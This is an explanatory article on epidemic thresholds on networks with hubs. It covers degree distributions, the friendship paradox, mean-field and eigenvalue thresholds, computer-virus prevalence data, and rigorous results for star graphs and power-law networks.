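# Epidemic Thresholds on Networks with Hubs, and the Protection of Hubs

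## What is an epidemic threshold, and what is a network with hubs?

Network epidemiology studies how infections spread among individuals who each have contact with only some of the others. It represents a population as a network, in which the nodes are people, farms or computers and the links are the contacts along which an infection can pass. A node's degree, k, is the number of links it has. On an even network, all nodes have about the same degree. In many real populations, most nodes have a few links, and a handful, called hubs, have many times the average.

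*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a review by Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015), traces the mathematics of epidemics to Daniel Bernoulli in 1760 and its modern form to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. The simplest of these models give everyone the same chance of meeting everyone else. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani applied them to networks with hubs. The work that followed showed that an infection can persist on such a network at a rate of spread that would be too low on a network whose nodes have similar numbers of links. It also showed that protecting the hubs does far more to stop the infection than protecting the same number of nodes at random. Both results depend on the epidemic threshold and on some arithmetic about where links lead.

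### One infected node

Suppose a newly infected person has four healthy contacts. The infection passes along the link to each contact at a rate β, and the person recovers at a rate μ. If β is 0.05 per day and μ is 0.1 per day, the illness lasts 1/0.1 = 10 days on average, and the infection passes along each link an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times. This average equals β/μ, which is called the spreading rate, λ. With four links, the person infects two others on average.

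That is only an average. The person's four links together transmit the infection at a rate of 0.2 per day, and the person recovers at a rate of 0.1 per day, so the person has a one-in-three chance of recovering before infecting anybody.

Models differ in what happens after a person recovers. In the SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), the person becomes susceptible again and can be reinfected, even by someone they infected. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, use this model for computer viruses, because a cleaned machine stays clean only while its user keeps scanning attachments and new files. In the SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered), the person becomes immune or dies, and can no longer catch or spread the infection. The SIR model fits most strains of influenza better.

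The two models behave alike at first but differ in the long run. An SIS infection can settle at a steady prevalence, the share of nodes infected at a given time. An SIR infection always dies out because it uses up the susceptible nodes it needs, so the quantity of interest is how many nodes it infects in total.

In the example, the reproduction number, R0, is two. R0 is the average number of new infections that a typical early case causes, while nearly everyone else is still susceptible. On an even network, R0 = ⟨k⟩β/μ, or λ⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. The textbook *Network Science*, by the physicist Albert-László Barabási, lists values of 12 to 18 for measles, 5 to 7 for smallpox, and 2 to 3 for the influenza of 1918. Because R0 depends on ⟨k⟩, each value applies to a disease in a particular population, and the same virus has a lower R0 where people have fewer contacts.

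### The threshold on an even network

If each early case causes more than one other, the infection grows, and if each causes fewer than one, it shrinks. The epidemic threshold, λc, is the spreading rate at which one regime gives way to the other. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive it for the SIS model from the balance of infection and recovery. Let ρ be the prevalence, and measure time in average infectious periods, so that the recovery rate is 1 and the infection rate per link is λ. Then

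dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ)

The first term on the right describes recovery. Infected nodes make up a share ρ of the network and recover at rate 1. The second term describes new infections. Each infected node has ⟨k⟩ links and passes the infection along each one at rate λ, but only a fraction 1 − ρ of those links lead to a healthy node.

At the start ρ is tiny, 1 − ρ is almost 1, and the right-hand side is close to (λ⟨k⟩ − 1)ρ. So prevalence rises if λ⟨k⟩ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, which puts the threshold at

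λc = 1/⟨k⟩

This is the condition R0 = 1 in other symbols. The same equation also gives the level at which an SIS infection settles. Setting dρ/dt to zero leaves two solutions, ρ = 0 and ρ = (λ − λc)/λ, and the second is positive only above the threshold. With four links per node, λc is 0.25. An infection with λ = 0.5 settles with half the nodes infected, one with λ = 0.3 settles at about 17%, and one with λ = 0.2 dies out. An SIR infection has the same threshold in this approximation. An outbreak stays small below the threshold, however large the network is, but can reach a sizeable share of all nodes above it.

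The derivation gives a threshold of 1/⟨k⟩, which is too low because it treats an infected node's neighbours as a fair sample of the population. One of those neighbours is usually the node that infected it, so some links produce no new infections. The error is largest where nodes have few links.

The threshold is also sharp only on an infinitely large network. On a finite network, an SIS infection eventually dies out by chance, because it cannot return once the last case has recovered. Above the threshold, though, the expected time until it dies out grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so on a large network the infection can be treated as persistent.

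### Degree distributions and hubs

So far we have described the network with one number, ⟨k⟩. A fuller description is the degree distribution, P(k), the share of nodes with degree k.

The classic even network is the random network that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing a link. Its degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so they cluster around the average, ⟨k⟩, with a standard deviation of √⟨k⟩, and very large degrees practically never occur.

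In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k, P(k), falls roughly as k^−γ, with γ usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, doubling the degree divides the share of nodes by about 5.7, whether the degree goes from 5 to 10 or from 5,000 to 10,000. These networks are called scale-free because they have no typical degree.

A map of the University of Notre Dame's website from 1998 gives a feeling for the difference. According to *Network Science*, it held 325,729 pages with an average of 4.6 incoming links, and the best-linked page had 10,721. Had the share of pages fallen exponentially with degree, the largest hub would have had about 14 links. A pure power law with the exponent fitted to these data would give about 95,000. That is nine times too many, but it misses by far less than the exponential does. (How closely real networks follow power laws is a matter of dispute.)

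The average of the squared degree, ⟨k²⟩, matters most for epidemics. Squaring gives hubs great weight, so a node with 100 links adds as much to ⟨k²⟩ as 10,000 nodes with one link each. On a power-law network, the nodes of degree k contribute to ⟨k²⟩ in proportion to k² × k^−γ = k^(2−γ). When γ is 3 or less, these contributions shrink too slowly for their sum to converge, so ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows and larger hubs appear. The average degree, ⟨k⟩, converges if γ is above 2. Two networks can therefore have the same ⟨k⟩ and very different ⟨k²⟩.

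In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Réka Albert proposed an explanation of how hubs arise. In their model, a network starts with a few nodes and grows by one node at a time. Each new node brings m links, and each link goes to an existing node with a probability proportional to that node's degree, so a node with four links is twice as likely to gain the next one as a node with two. Under this rule, called preferential attachment, the more links a node has, the faster it gains others. A node that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links by step t. After 10,000 steps, the node from step 100 has about ten times the links it arrived with, while the node from step 2,500 has only about twice as many.

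The power law follows from that growth rule. A node has more than k links if it joined before step m²t/k². The share of nodes with more than k links is therefore m²/k². As k rises, this share falls at the rate 2m²/k³, which is a power law with γ = 3.

Barabási and Albert also ran the model without growth and without preferential attachment, removing one at a time. Large degrees became exponentially rare when new nodes were equally likely to link to any existing node. With preferential attachment but a fixed number of nodes, the degrees followed a power law early on, but links kept being added until every node was joined to all the others.

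*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces the idea, which predates the model, to Price's 1976 work on "cumulative advantage", and warns that people often read a power law as evidence of preferential attachment. A power law is weak evidence of this, because one can also build a network with any chosen set of degrees by joining nodes at random, although the result differs in other respects from a grown network. *Network Science* explains that preferential attachment produces a pure power law only when the preference is exactly proportional to degree. A weaker preference limits the size of hubs, and a much stronger one gives nearly all links to a few of them. Measurements on film actors and scientific co-authors suggest a preference slightly weaker than proportional. The arithmetic that follows needs only the degrees, regardless of how they arose.

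### Where a random link leads

A node picked at random has expected degree ⟨k⟩, but a node at the end of a randomly picked link tends to have more links than that. The sociologist Scott Feld described this effect for friendships in 1991, and it is now called the friendship paradox. He explained in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends than You Do* that somebody with 40 friends appears in 40 people's circles of friends, while somebody with one friend appears in only one. Any count of friends' friends therefore includes popular people many times.

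In symbols, a node of degree k sits at the end of k links, so a random link leads to it with a probability proportional to k. The average degree at the end of a random link is the sum of k × k over all nodes, divided by the sum of k:

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + (variance of k)/⟨k⟩

The second form is Feld's. The excess over the average depends on how uneven the degrees are, and it is zero only if all nodes have the same degree. Feld checked this against James Coleman's survey of friendships in American high schools. The girls at one school had 2.7 friends on average, and their friends had 3.4.

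A network of 100 nodes shows the effect at full strength. Let 90 nodes have 2 links each and 10 have 20 links each, and join the link ends in random pairs, allowing two hubs to share more than one link. The average degree is

⟨k⟩ = (90 × 2 + 10 × 20)/100 = 3.8

and the average squared degree is

⟨k²⟩ = (90 × 4 + 10 × 400)/100 = 43.6

The ten hubs have 200 of the network's 380 link ends. A random link therefore leads to a hub 53% of the time, although hubs are a tenth of the nodes. The node it leads to has an average degree of 43.6/3.8, or 11.5, about three times the average degree of the network.

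An Erdős–Rényi network with the same average would contain a node of 20 or more links about four times in a billion, and a random link in it would lead to a node with 4.8 links on average. The excess on such a network is always exactly one link, as Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020) show in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*. The same division works for any network whose degrees are known, and for four real ones *Network Science* gives the figures:

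| Network | ⟨k⟩ | ⟨k²⟩ | Average degree at the end of a random link | The same on an even random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, western US | 2.67 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Internet routers | 6.34 | 240.1 | 38 | 7.3 |
| Scientific co-authors | 8.08 | 178.2 | 22 | 9.1 |
| Film actors who shared a cast | 83.71 | 47,353.7 | 566 | 84.7 |
| The 100-node example | 3.8 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

Connections in the power grid are spread about as evenly as they would be by chance. They are spread much less evenly in the other three real networks. On the Internet, a router reached by following a link has, on average, six times as many connections as the average router.

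The popular version of the paradox, that most people have fewer friends than their friends do, is a different claim and can be false. Cantwell and colleagues give the example of 1,000 nodes that are all joined to one another except for one missing link. In this network, 998 nodes have more links than their neighbours average, but the other two fall far enough below their neighbours that the average difference across all nodes still favours the neighbours. Lee (2025), in *Friendship-paradox paradox*, makes the general point that the inequality between averages does not determine how many nodes have fewer links than their neighbours. The popular version does hold in the 100-node example, where about 70 nodes, those with 2 links and at least one hub for a neighbour, have fewer links than their neighbours average.

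Who is joined to whom also matters. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree over all link ends, and a particular node's neighbours can be expected to match it only if nodes are joined at random. In many social networks, well-connected people tend to know each other, which weakens the effect for everybody else. Random joining is still a decent first approximation, though with a visible error. Cantwell and colleagues compared 32 real social networks with predictions of the average gap between a node's degree and that of its neighbours. Predictions from the degrees alone accounted for 77% of the variation between networks, and including the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree raised that to 93%.

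An infection travels along links, so a newly infected node is one at the end of a link. In the 100-node example, such a node has on average about ten other links. This is why the threshold on an uneven network depends on ⟨k²⟩ as well as ⟨k⟩.

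## Why can a network with hubs lack a threshold?

In the 1990s, computer viruses did not behave as the even-network model predicts. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM, collected virus incidents from a large, stable population of PCs and built some of the first epidemic models of computer viruses. They reported in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) that only a small fraction of known viruses turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially and infected surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses. Kephart, White and Chess reported in *Computers and epidemiology* (1993) that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than the exponential growth some people had claimed.

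Kephart and White could explain the slow growth. People exchange software mostly within small circles, so a virus soon runs out of new machines to infect nearby. Low prevalence over long periods is harder to explain. According to Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, viruses that survived typically settled at about one computer in 1,000, or fewer. On an even network, an SIS infection settles at a prevalence of (λ − λc)/λ, so a prevalence of 0.001 requires a spreading rate just 0.1% above the threshold. With six links per node, λ would have to lie between 0.16667 and 0.16683. One virus might have a spreading rate in that range by chance, but it is unlikely that all the surviving viruses did.

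*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) added a second difficulty by measuring how long computer viruses last. Using prevalence reports published in the magazine *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000, it sorted 814 viruses into three groups. File viruses infect programs, boot viruses infect the part of a disk that starts the computer, and macro viruses infect documents. For each group, the paper calculated the share of viruses still in circulation a given time after they first appeared. This share dropped sharply in the first two months, because most viruses never spread widely. It then fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and six to nine months for file viruses. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report.

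Such long lifetimes suggest that the spreading rate is well above the threshold, even though the low prevalence suggests that it is almost exactly at the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that this contradiction came from wrongly assuming that all nodes have about the same number of links.

### The derivation

On an even network, a single prevalence, ρ, describes the state of the infection. On a network with hubs, each degree needs its own prevalence, ρk, which is the share of nodes with k links that are infected. With time again measured in average infectious periods, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, start from

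dρk/dt = −ρk + λk(1 − ρk)Θ

The first term is recovery, as before, and the second is infection. A node with k links is healthy with probability 1 − ρk, and each of its links exposes it at rate λ if the node at the other end is infected, which happens with probability Θ.

Θ is not the overall prevalence, because a random link is more likely to lead to a hub. Nodes of degree k hold a share kP(k)/⟨k⟩ of all link ends, and a share ρk of those nodes are infected. Adding up over all degrees gives

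Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρk

In the steady state, recovery balances infection at every degree. Setting dρk/dt to zero gives

ρk = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

so the more links a node has, the more of the time it spends infected. But Θ depends on all the ρk, and each ρk depends on Θ. Substituting the one into the other leaves a condition on Θ alone, the self-consistency condition:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) × λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

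Θ = 0 always satisfies this equation, since a network without infection stays that way. The infection can persist only if there is a second solution, with Θ above zero. Plotting both sides against Θ shows when there is one. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side starts at zero, flattens as it rises, and never reaches 1. If it starts steeper than the line, it must cross the line at some Θ above zero, and that crossing is the second solution. Otherwise it stays below the line, and there is no second solution.

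When Θ is tiny, the denominator 1 + λkΘ is almost 1, and the right side is close to (λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩)Θ. Its starting slope is therefore λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which exceeds 1 when λ is above

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

There is a quicker way to read this result. An early case is a node at the end of a link, so it has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average, and it passes the infection along each of them λ times. R0 is therefore λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and the threshold is where R0 equals 1. If all nodes have the same degree, ⟨k²⟩ is ⟨k⟩² and the formula reduces to the even-network threshold, 1/⟨k⟩. Degree enters as a square because a hub's links matter twice. They make the hub more likely to catch the infection, and then they give it more nodes to infect. (Epidemiologists who study sexually transmitted infections already knew that variation in the number of partners lowers the threshold.)

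In the 100-node example, with 90 nodes of 2 links and 10 of 20, λc is 3.8/43.6, or 0.087. An even network with the same average has a threshold of 1/3.8, or 0.263, three times as high. If λ is 0.15, the infection dies out on the even network. On a large network with the example's mix of degrees, the self-consistency condition gives Θ = 0.27, and the infection settles at 45% of the hubs, 8% of the other nodes, and 11% of all nodes.

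The derivation is called degree-based mean-field theory because it treats all nodes of equal degree alike and ignores which nodes are linked. According to *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010), it is exact only on a network whose links are constantly reshuffled, and exact results for fixed networks give a corrected threshold. The derivation also assumes that links join nodes at random, but this matters less. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* shows that when ⟨k²⟩ is infinite, the SIS threshold is zero whether hubs tend to link to other hubs or to nodes with few links.

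### Why ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit

The threshold falls to zero if ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit while ⟨k⟩ does not. On a power-law network, whether this happens depends on γ. In a Barabási–Albert network, γ is 3. If each new node brings three links, nodes with 3 to 6 links contribute about 12.5 to ⟨k²⟩. Nodes with 6 to 12 links are a quarter as common, but their squared degrees are four times as large, so they also contribute about 12.5. So do nodes with 3,000 to 6,000 links, if the network is big enough to have them. Every doubling of the largest degree adds the same amount, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the largest degree increases.

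With γ = 2.5, nodes become only 2.8 times rarer with each doubling of degree, so each range of degrees contributes about 1.4 times as much to ⟨k²⟩ as the one before, and most of the total comes from the largest hubs. With γ = 3.5, nodes become 5.7 times rarer, so each range contributes about 0.7 times as much as the one before, and the sum converges.

In this theory, an infinite scale-free network therefore has no threshold if γ is 3 or less. Above 3, it has one. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out the general case in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*. With γ = 3.5 and at least three links per node, λc is 0.111, against 0.2 for an even network with the same average. Prevalence also rises slowly from that threshold, in proportion to the square of the infection's distance above it, so doubling the distance quadruples prevalence. Prevalence rises from the threshold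 as it does on an even network only when γ is above 4.

### Why the prevalence is so low

A network with no threshold sounds like one on which everything spreads everywhere. But the same equations give very low prevalence when λ is small. For the Barabási–Albert network the self-consistency condition has an explicit solution, and at small λ the overall prevalence is

ρ ≈ 2exp(−1/(mλ))

where m is the number of links each new node brings. This is above zero for every positive λ, but it shrinks extremely fast as λ falls. The table compares a Barabási–Albert network with m = 3, and so an average degree of 6, with an even network of the same average. Its figures come from the full solution, since the short formula holds only at small λ.

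| Spreading rate λ | Prevalence, even network | Prevalence, Barabási–Albert network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% |

Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the prevalence by a factor of about 26. At the high-λ end of the table, the even network has more infection. Hubs let a weak infection persist, but they do not help a strong one reach more of the population, because a network with large hubs must also have many nodes with fewer links than average.

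A weak infection persists on this network because the hubs keep catching it from their many neighbours and passing it back. By the formula for ρk, a node with 1/(λΘ) links is infected half the time. That is about 80 links at λ = 0.1 and about 2,350 at λ = 0.05. A node with only three links is infected less than 4% of the time at λ = 0.1 and about 0.13% of the time at λ = 0.05. Since nearly all nodes have few links, the overall prevalence is tiny.

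Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked this with simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes, starting with half of the nodes infected. At every network size, the logarithm of the prevalence fell in a straight line as 1/λ rose, as the formula predicts. The fitted value of m was 2.5 instead of 3, so prevalence fell somewhat faster than predicted. For comparison, they simulated a network whose nodes all had close to six links. It had a clear threshold at 0.164, close to the predicted 0.167.

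The simulated infections also persisted much as the real viruses did. At λ = 0.065, many died out early, and the number of surviving infections then declined exponentially, more slowly on larger networks. Outbreaks that began at a single node grew as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth and consistent with what Kephart and White had seen.

This is a good match, but the evidence that viruses spread on such networks was indirect. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred that all three groups spread on networks resembling the Internet, because many viruses travelled as e-mail attachments and the three groups had similar survival curves. They suggested that even the network of friends willing to swap infected floppy disks might be similar. They had not mapped any of these networks, though, and Kephart and White's small circles of software exchange also explain the slow growth.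 The routes that worms take vary a great deal.

The exponentially small prevalence is also specific to γ = 3. In the general solution, prevalence is proportional to λ^(1/(3−γ)) when γ is between 2 and 3. At γ = 2.5, roughly the value Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani quote for the Internet, prevalence is proportional to λ², so halving the spreading rate divides prevalence by only four.

### Infections that leave immunity

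An SIR infection never settles at a steady prevalence, so its threshold needs a different argument. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002) reduces the problem to which links can transmit the infection.

The transmissibility T is the probability that an infected node infects a given susceptible neighbour before recovering. If infection passes along a link at rate β and the node recovers at rate μ, then T = β/(β + μ), or λ/(1 + λ). Nobody catches an SIR infection twice, so we can decide in advance which links will transmit it by marking each link with probability T. The infection then reaches exactly the nodes connected to the first case by a path of marked links, and the size of the outbreak is the size of that cluster. Physicists call this problem bond percolation and had already worked out much of its mathematics.

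The threshold is the point at which the clusters become large. Follow a marked link to a new node. That node has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average, and the infection has just arrived by one of them. The remaining links include T(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1) marked ones on average, and the cluster can keep growing if that number is above 1. The critical transmissibility is therefore

Tc = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

For the 100-node example, Tc is 3.8/39.8, or 0.095, which corresponds to a spreading rate of 0.106. The SIS formula gave a lower rate, 0.087, because, like the even-network formula, it counts the link back to the infector. On an Erdős–Rényi network with the same average degree, Tc is 0.263. Like the SIS threshold, Tc goes to zero when ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit.

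Newman tested the formula on networks of 100,000 nodes whose degrees followed a power law with an exponent of 2 up to about ten links and fell off exponentially after that. The hubs were modest in size, and only about one node in 800 had more than 20 links. The threshold was T = 0.329 by the formula and about 0.32 in the simulations. Even with hubs this modest, the standard model, in which everybody mixes with everybody and each case infects the same number of others on average, gave a threshold of 0.558, which is about 70% too high.

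The mapping onto percolation is flawed because Newman assumed that the links leading out of one person transmit independently. Someone who stays ill for a long time is more likely to infect all of their contacts, so transmission along one link is correlated with transmission along the others. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrects this without changing the threshold or the final size of an epidemic.

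A more serious limitation is the assumption that hubs transmit along each of their links as readily as other nodes do. Somebody with 200 contacts may spend much less time with each of them than somebody with two. Newman considered the case in which the transmissibility of an infected node with k links is T = T₁/k, where T₁ is the transmissibility for a node with a single link. Such a node infects T₁(k − 1)/k others on average. This is always less than one, since T₁ is a probability, so no epidemic can occur however widely degrees vary. Epidemics become possible only if transmissibility falls more slowly than 1/k over at least part of the range of degrees.

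### Networks of finite size

Real networks are finite, and Robert May and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that a finite network always has a threshold above zero. Its largest hub has a limited number of links, so ⟨k²⟩ is finite. The practical question is how low the threshold is.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, calculated it. In a Barabási–Albert network of N nodes, the largest degree is about m√N. Cutting off the sum for ⟨k²⟩ at that degree gives m² ln N, while ⟨k⟩ stays close to 2m, so

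λc ≈ 2/(m ln N)

This decline is slow because it is logarithmic. When γ is below 3, the threshold falls much faster, as a power of N. The figures below are for networks in which every node has at least three links.

| Number of nodes | λc with γ = 3 (Barabási–Albert) | λc with γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| One million | 0.048 | 0.0033 |
| One billion | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
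| Even network with the same average degree | 0.167 | 0.111 |

On the Barabási–Albert network, going from a million nodes to a billion lowers the threshold by only a third, so "no threshold" is a poor description of any such network that could exist. Still, the threshold is only 58% of the even-network value with a thousand nodes, and 29% with a million. With γ = 2.5 and a million nodes, it is about a thirtieth of that value.

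A person or machine may also be able to maintain only so many contacts, however large the population is. This limit weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani find that when γ is 2.5 and the degree distribution falls off exponentially beyond a few hundred links, the threshold is about one-tenth as high as on an even network.

Finite size also affects how well hubs explain the computer viruses. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that their model accounted for low prevalence without any tuning of the spreading rates, and this is true on an infinite network. With m = 3, every λ up to 0.044 gives a prevalence of one in 1,000 or less on an infinite Barabási–Albert network. But 0.044 is below the threshold of a network with a million nodes, so the infection would die out there. Solving the self-consistency condition again with the largest degree that a million nodes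 allow shows that the infection persists at or below one in 1,000 only when λ is between 0.048 and 0.051. The top of that range is 6% above the bottom, compared with 0.1% on an even network. With a billion nodes the range is 0.032 to 0.044, and with a million nodes and γ = 2.5 it is 0.0033 to 0.0058. Low prevalence on a network of realistic size therefore still requires some coincidence in the spreading rates, though a much less extreme one than the even-network model required.

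## Is the threshold really zero when the mathematics is done exactly?

The mean-field formula, λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, gives an infinite power-law network a threshold above zero only if γ is above 3. The same is true of the exact threshold for SIR infections, but for SIS infections the exact threshold is zero at every γ above 2, because a large enough hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another. However, the network may have to be enormous for this to happen.

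### What the mean-field derivation leaves out

The mean-field equations describe a network whose links keep changing. On a fixed network, a hub keeps the same neighbours, so it can infect them, recover, and catch the infection back from them.

The equations also ignore correlations between neighbours. The neighbour that infected a node is usually still infected, so the infection spreads less easily than the equations predict.

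This second error matters even without hubs. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) discusses random networks whose nodes all have the same degree. With three links per node, treating the nodes as independent gives a threshold of 1/3. Treating each linked pair exactly, and everything around it as an average, gives 1/2, which still disagrees noticeably with simulations. Cantwell and Moore came much closer by tracking roughly how long ago each healthy node recovered, since a node that recovered recently is more likely to have infected neighbours. Nobody has solved the SIS model exactly, even for nodes arranged in a line.

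### The eigenvalue threshold

To take account of who is linked to whom, give each node i its own probability of infection, pᵢ. The adjacency matrix, A, is a table with a row and a column for every node, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. Then

dpᵢ/dt = −pᵢ + λ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ

The sum is the expected number of infected neighbours. While the infection is rare, 1 − pᵢ is almost 1, and what matters is the effect of multiplying by A, which replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. Some patterns of values keep their shape under this operation and are only scaled by a constant factor, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is Λ1, and the pattern that belongs to it grows at the rate λΛ1 − 1. The threshold is therefore

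λc = 1/Λ1

If every node has k links, Λ1 is k, and the threshold is the same as for an even network. The mean-field formula is also a special case, because Λ1 becomes ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ when each entry of A is replaced with the chance that two nodes of those degrees share a link.

Yang Wang and colleagues proposed the eigenvalue threshold in 2003. The journal version, *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, states the assumption behind it. An exact description of N nodes needs 2^N states, one for every combination of healthy and infected nodes. To avoid tracking them all, the paper treats the infections of different nodes as independent, which leaves out the correlations between neighbours.

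One half of the result needs no such assumption. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, compared the real infection with an inflated version in which a node can carry several infections at once. The inflated version always has at least as many infections as the real one, and its expected numbers follow the linear equation exactly. If λ is below 1/Λ1, those numbers shrink exponentially, so the real infection must die out, in an expected time of at most (ln N + 1)/(1 − λΛ1). On a network of a million nodes, an infection at half the eigenvalue threshold lasts at most about 30 infectious periods on average. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, proved a counterpart for SIR infections, that below 1/Λ1 an outbreak that starts small stays small.

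The other half, that an infection above 1/Λ1 persists, has no general proof. Ganesh and colleagues proved long survival only under a stronger condition, that every group of nodes up to a certain size has enough links leading out of it. The two conditions nearly coincide on a network where every node is linked to every other, but they differ widely on a star.

### A hub and its leaves

A star is one hub linked to k leaves that have no other links. If λ is small, the hub infects about λk leaves in one infectious period. Each infected leaf passes the infection back λ times on average, so one infection of the hub leads to about λ²k reinfections. That number exceeds 1 when λ is above 1/√k.

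The eigenvalue gives the same answer. Let the hub have the value x and each leaf the value y. Multiplying by A gives the hub ky and each leaf x. If this scales both values by Λ, then ky = Λx and x = Λy, so Λ² = k and the largest eigenvalue is Λ1 = √k. With 10,000 leaves, the threshold 1/Λ1 is 0.01. The mean-field formula gives 2/(k + 1), or about 0.0002, which is fifty times too low because the formula allows the hub's links to lead back to the hub.

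How long the infection lasts depends on what happens when the hub recovers. The infection then survives only if an infected leaf reinfects the hub before all the leaves recover. Each infected leaf recovers before reinfecting the hub with probability 1/(1 + λ), so m infected leaves all fail to reinfect it with probability 1/(1 + λ)^m. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, by Claudio Castellano and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, gives the approximate steady state of a star, which determines m. The table uses λ = 0.1.

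| Leaves | Infected leaves, on average | Chance that the infection dies out when the hub recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 82 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 2,000 | 173 | 1 in 14 million |
| 3,000 | 264 | 1 in 80 billion |

At small λ this chance is about e^(1 − λ²k), so for a fixed λ the survival time grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, give a rigorous version of this result, which they credit to Berger and colleagues. When λ²k is large, an infection that starts at the hub almost certainly lasts for at least e^(λ²k/10) infectious periods.

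The same expression shows why exceeding 1/Λ1 does not guarantee long survival. Suppose λ is three times 1/√k for every star. Then λ²k is always 9, and the infection is no more likely to survive each recovery of the hub in a larger star than in a smaller one. Ganesh and colleagues proved that, for any constant multiple of 1/√k, the survival time grows only like the logarithm of k. For exponential survival, λ has to exceed 1/√k by a factor that grows with k.

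Stars matter for other networks because a network's Λ1 is at least as large as the Λ1 of any part of it. A network whose largest hub has k_max links contains a star with k_max leaves, so its Λ1 is at least √k_max.

Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, apply the same inequality to communities, groups of nodes with many links inside and few links out. They calculate 1/Λ1 for each community as if it stood alone, and call the list of values a threshold set. They prove that no community has a lower value than the whole network. In a network of recorded contacts in the English town of Haslemere, the value was 0.159 for the whole network and ranged from 0.201 to 0.391 for its eight communities. Hoang and Nguyen conclude that an infection able to break out in one community will break out across the whole network. That follows within the independent-node equations,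 which their simulations also used. They had also removed links from the hubs beforehand, cutting the largest degree from 37 to 8, so the test provides no evidence about hubs.

### The dispute over γ above 3

With γ = 3.5 and at least three links per node, mean-field theory puts the threshold at 0.111, so an infection with λ = 0.1 should die out quickly. Chatterjee and Durrett proved that it can persist on a large enough network. For any γ above 3 and any λ above zero, an SIS infection that starts with all nodes infected lasts at least exp(N^(1−δ)) infectious periods, for any fixed δ above zero. During that time, the share of infected nodes stays above a fixed positive level. Both results hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows.

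The proof relies on many hubs reinfecting one another. Take all nodes with at least N^ε links, for some small ε, and call such a hub lit if enough of its neighbours are infected. By the argument for the star, a lit hub stays lit for a time that is exponential in N^ε. Any two nodes are at most about ln N links apart, so an infection starting at one hub reaches and lights another with a probability that falls only as a power of N. A lit hub lasts long enough for a great many such attempts, so lit hubs relight the others faster than they go out, and more than three-quarters of the hubs stay lit.

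An infection that persists can still be rare, as in the mean-field theory below γ = 3. Chatterjee and Durrett show that, for small λ, prevalence falls as a power of λ, with an exponent between γ − 1 and 2γ − 3. At γ = 3.5, halving λ divides prevalence by roughly 6 to 16.

Physicists largely overlooked this result. In 2010, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras drew attention to it in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* and traced the effect to the largest hub. On power-law networks, Λ1 is roughly the larger of √k_max and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. For γ below 2.5, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is larger, and the mean-field threshold is about right. For γ above 2.5, √k_max is larger, so the threshold is about 1/√k_max, which goes to zero as the largest hub grows. In their simulations at γ = 3.5, a network whose largest hub had fewer than 1/λ² links had about as many infected nodes as an isolated star with a hub of the same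 size. When the largest hub had well over 1/λ² links, the number of infected nodes grew in proportion to the size of the network.

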